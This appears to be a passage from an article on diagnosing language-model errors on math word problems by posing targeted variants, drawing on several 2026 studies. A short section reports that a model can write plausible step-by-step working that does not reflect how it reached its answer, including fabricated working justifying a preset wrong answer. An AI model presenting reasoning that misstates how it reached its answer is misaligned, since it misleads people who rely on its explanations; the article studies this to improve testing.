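|---|---|---|---|---|
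| Misspellings and other noise | None | None | None | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | 1 | None |
| Extra background | None | None | 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored 94 and 89 percent on the original problems, but they failed on very different variations of them. A developer can learn more from this pattern of failures than from the average score. The pattern is weak evidence about recall, though, because the variations keep the original answer, so a model that had memorized it could still be correct.

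Golsefid scored the numerical answers only as right or wrong, so the results show where models fail but not which method they used. The conflicting instructions would be worth examining further because some of them hint at a wrong operation, and the tester can calculate the answer it would give. If the model gives that answer, it probably followed the hint. Other wrong answers would suggest that the added text merely confused it.

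The study did record how the models failed on the unanswerable questions. All four noticed that essential information was missing in 92 to 95 percent of cases. When the premise was impossible, Phi-4-mini noticed in 47 percent of cases and the other three in only 7 or 8 percent. They typically carried out the calculation and gave a number.

The instruction to give a final number can't fully explain this, since the same models declined to give one when information was missing. A likelier reason is that the arithmetic can still be done when a premise is impossible, so a model that only looks for a calculation can still produce a number. GPT-4o mini graded these responses, and no human checked its grades.

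*Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, from May 2026, compared three ways of solving the same 1,000 pairs of problems with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model reasoned in ordinary language, wrote a single program, or wrote code one step at a time and saw each result before continuing. When it reasoned in ordinary language, it solved the original but failed the variant in 18 pairs, and did the reverse in 5. The counts were 31 and 14 with a single program, and 25 and 11 with step-by-step code. The differences between the three ways were not statistically significant, but the wrong answers to individual problems can help identify the cause of a failure.

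In one problem, Mike stops writing to two of his five pen pals. Each of the other three sends him two five-page letters a week, and he answers each letter with one of the same length. He writes a page in six minutes, so the correct answer is three hours of writing a week. With step-by-step code, the model answered 6 in all eight runs of the original problem and got three of eight variants wrong. The paper suggests that the model counted the letters Mike received as well as those he sent.

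That explanation predicts exactly double the right answer, so it fits the 6. But the eight runs count as only one piece of evidence, because the researcher set the model to choose the most probable word every time. The three failed variants are more useful, because answers that were also double the right ones would support the explanation and scattered values would count against it. The five variants that the model solved already show that it didn't always double the letters.

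A repeated wrong answer can also reveal a faulty reference answer. One problem asks how much Pat will spend to fill a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she needs to leave 1.5 feet between plants. She already owns 17 flowers, and each new one costs $6. All three solution methods gave about $162 every time, but the reference answer is $342. The paper attributes this to a fundamental misunderstanding by the model.

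The model's answer is closer to the correct cost than the reference answer is. The reference answer comes from dividing 111 by 1.5 to get 74 plants, which ignores the width of the flowers. Allowing 2.5 feet for each flower and the gap after it gives 44 plants, so Pat would buy 27 for $162. This is slightly low because the last flower needs no gap after it. Forty-five flowers and 44 gaps fill exactly 111 feet, so Pat must buy 28 flowers for $168.

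In another problem, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This wording is ambiguous. He buys 20 corns if the comparison is with the 60 cannolis he has just bought, which makes the total 200, and 60 corns if it is with the 100 he now owns, which makes it 240. The model failed 9 of 11 variants with either kind of code, compared with 2 of 11 when it reasoned in words. The paper concludes that code makes a model more likely to set up the problem wrongly. But if the wrong answers to the variants all followed one of these readings, ambiguity would be a better explanation than a general weakness of code.

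### Different mistakes behind the same wrong answer

A match can still mislead, because different mistakes can produce the same wrong answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) took word problems and wrong answers from a collection of tutoring examples that GPT-3.5 had generated. They had Claude Sonnet 4 play a seventh-grade student and write up to 12 explanations for each wrong answer. Explanations for 1,848 questions passed several checks. For 52.6 percent of those questions, at least two distinct mistakes led to the same wrong answer.

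In one of their problems, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, and she uses 3 to sample her stew. She then has 12, so the package contained 10. A student who answers 4 may have subtracted every other number from 12, or may have thought that the 3 spoons added to the total, which leads to $x + 5 + 3 = 12$. Both mistakes give the same result for any numbers, so changing the numbers can't show which one the student made.

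Changing the story can show which of the two mistakes a model made. If Julia's husband takes 5 spoons instead of giving her 5, the package contained 20. A model that subtracts every number still gets 4, but one that treats the 3 spoons as added now gets 14.

The objection is weaker against a pattern of answers than against a single answer. Ikram and colleagues looked for mistakes that could explain one wrong answer to one problem, and far fewer mistakes would also predict the model's answers to several well-chosen variants. They also asked a model to invent the explanations, so their results show which mistakes could produce a wrong answer but not how often models make them.

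Even a consistent pattern of answers may fit two different mistakes. In the cyclist problem, a model that always multiplies Alicia's speed by 1.5 may have memorized the time, or it may have memorized the combined speed of 30 miles per hour and divided 45 by it. Both mistakes give the same answer in all five variants because the distance is always 45 miles. If the distance is 54 miles and the speeds are 12 for Alicia and 15 for the other cyclist, the memorized time gives 18, the memorized combined speed gives 21.6, and the right answer is 24.

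The tester can find such possibilities, including ones they had not considered, by reading the model's written work. If the model writes that the cyclists approach each other at 30 miles per hour, the tester has a specific hypothesis to check. The written work can also conflict with the pattern of answers. A model that writes the correct formula and then answers 18 may have obtained the answer another way.

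A model's written work may not show how it reached its answer, though, and a believable explanation may be wrong. In the spoon problem, Claude Sonnet 4 had to explain the wrong answer 4. It first found the correct answer, 10, then subtracted 6 without a good reason. A language model acting as judge gave 67.3 percent of the explanations the highest score for realism. But when a second model continued from each explanation with the explanation's final answer hidden, it reached the intended wrong answer only 42.9 percent of the time.

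The second model probably rejected some sound explanations as well as faulty ones. It was a small model trained for this task, and it had recovered the intended answer from working in the original collection only 70.2 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was also given the answer it had to justify, whereas a model solving a problem normally isn't. The experiment shows that models can write convincing working for an answer chosen in advance, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

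The same study shows that a strong model can be unreliable at following someone else's faulty working. When told to preserve every mistake, Claude Opus 4.6 still gave the correct answer in 70.4 percent of cases and the intended wrong answer in only 21.6 percent. A tester who relied on its answers could wrongly conclude that the working didn't lead to the wrong answer. Shrestha and colleagues avoided a similar problem by withholding the question from GPT-4o.

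The safest use of the model's written working is therefore to suggest the next variant. The tester chooses numbers or conditions for which the remaining explanations predict different answers, writes down the answer predicted by the explanation being tested, and poses the new problem without showing the model its earlier working. If the model's answer matches the prediction, this supports the explanation even if the written working was inaccurate.

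Repeating that variant shows whether the model makes the error consistently or only occasionally. Giving the model the start of a correct solution, as in PutnamGAP, tests whether it can finish once it has part of the plan.
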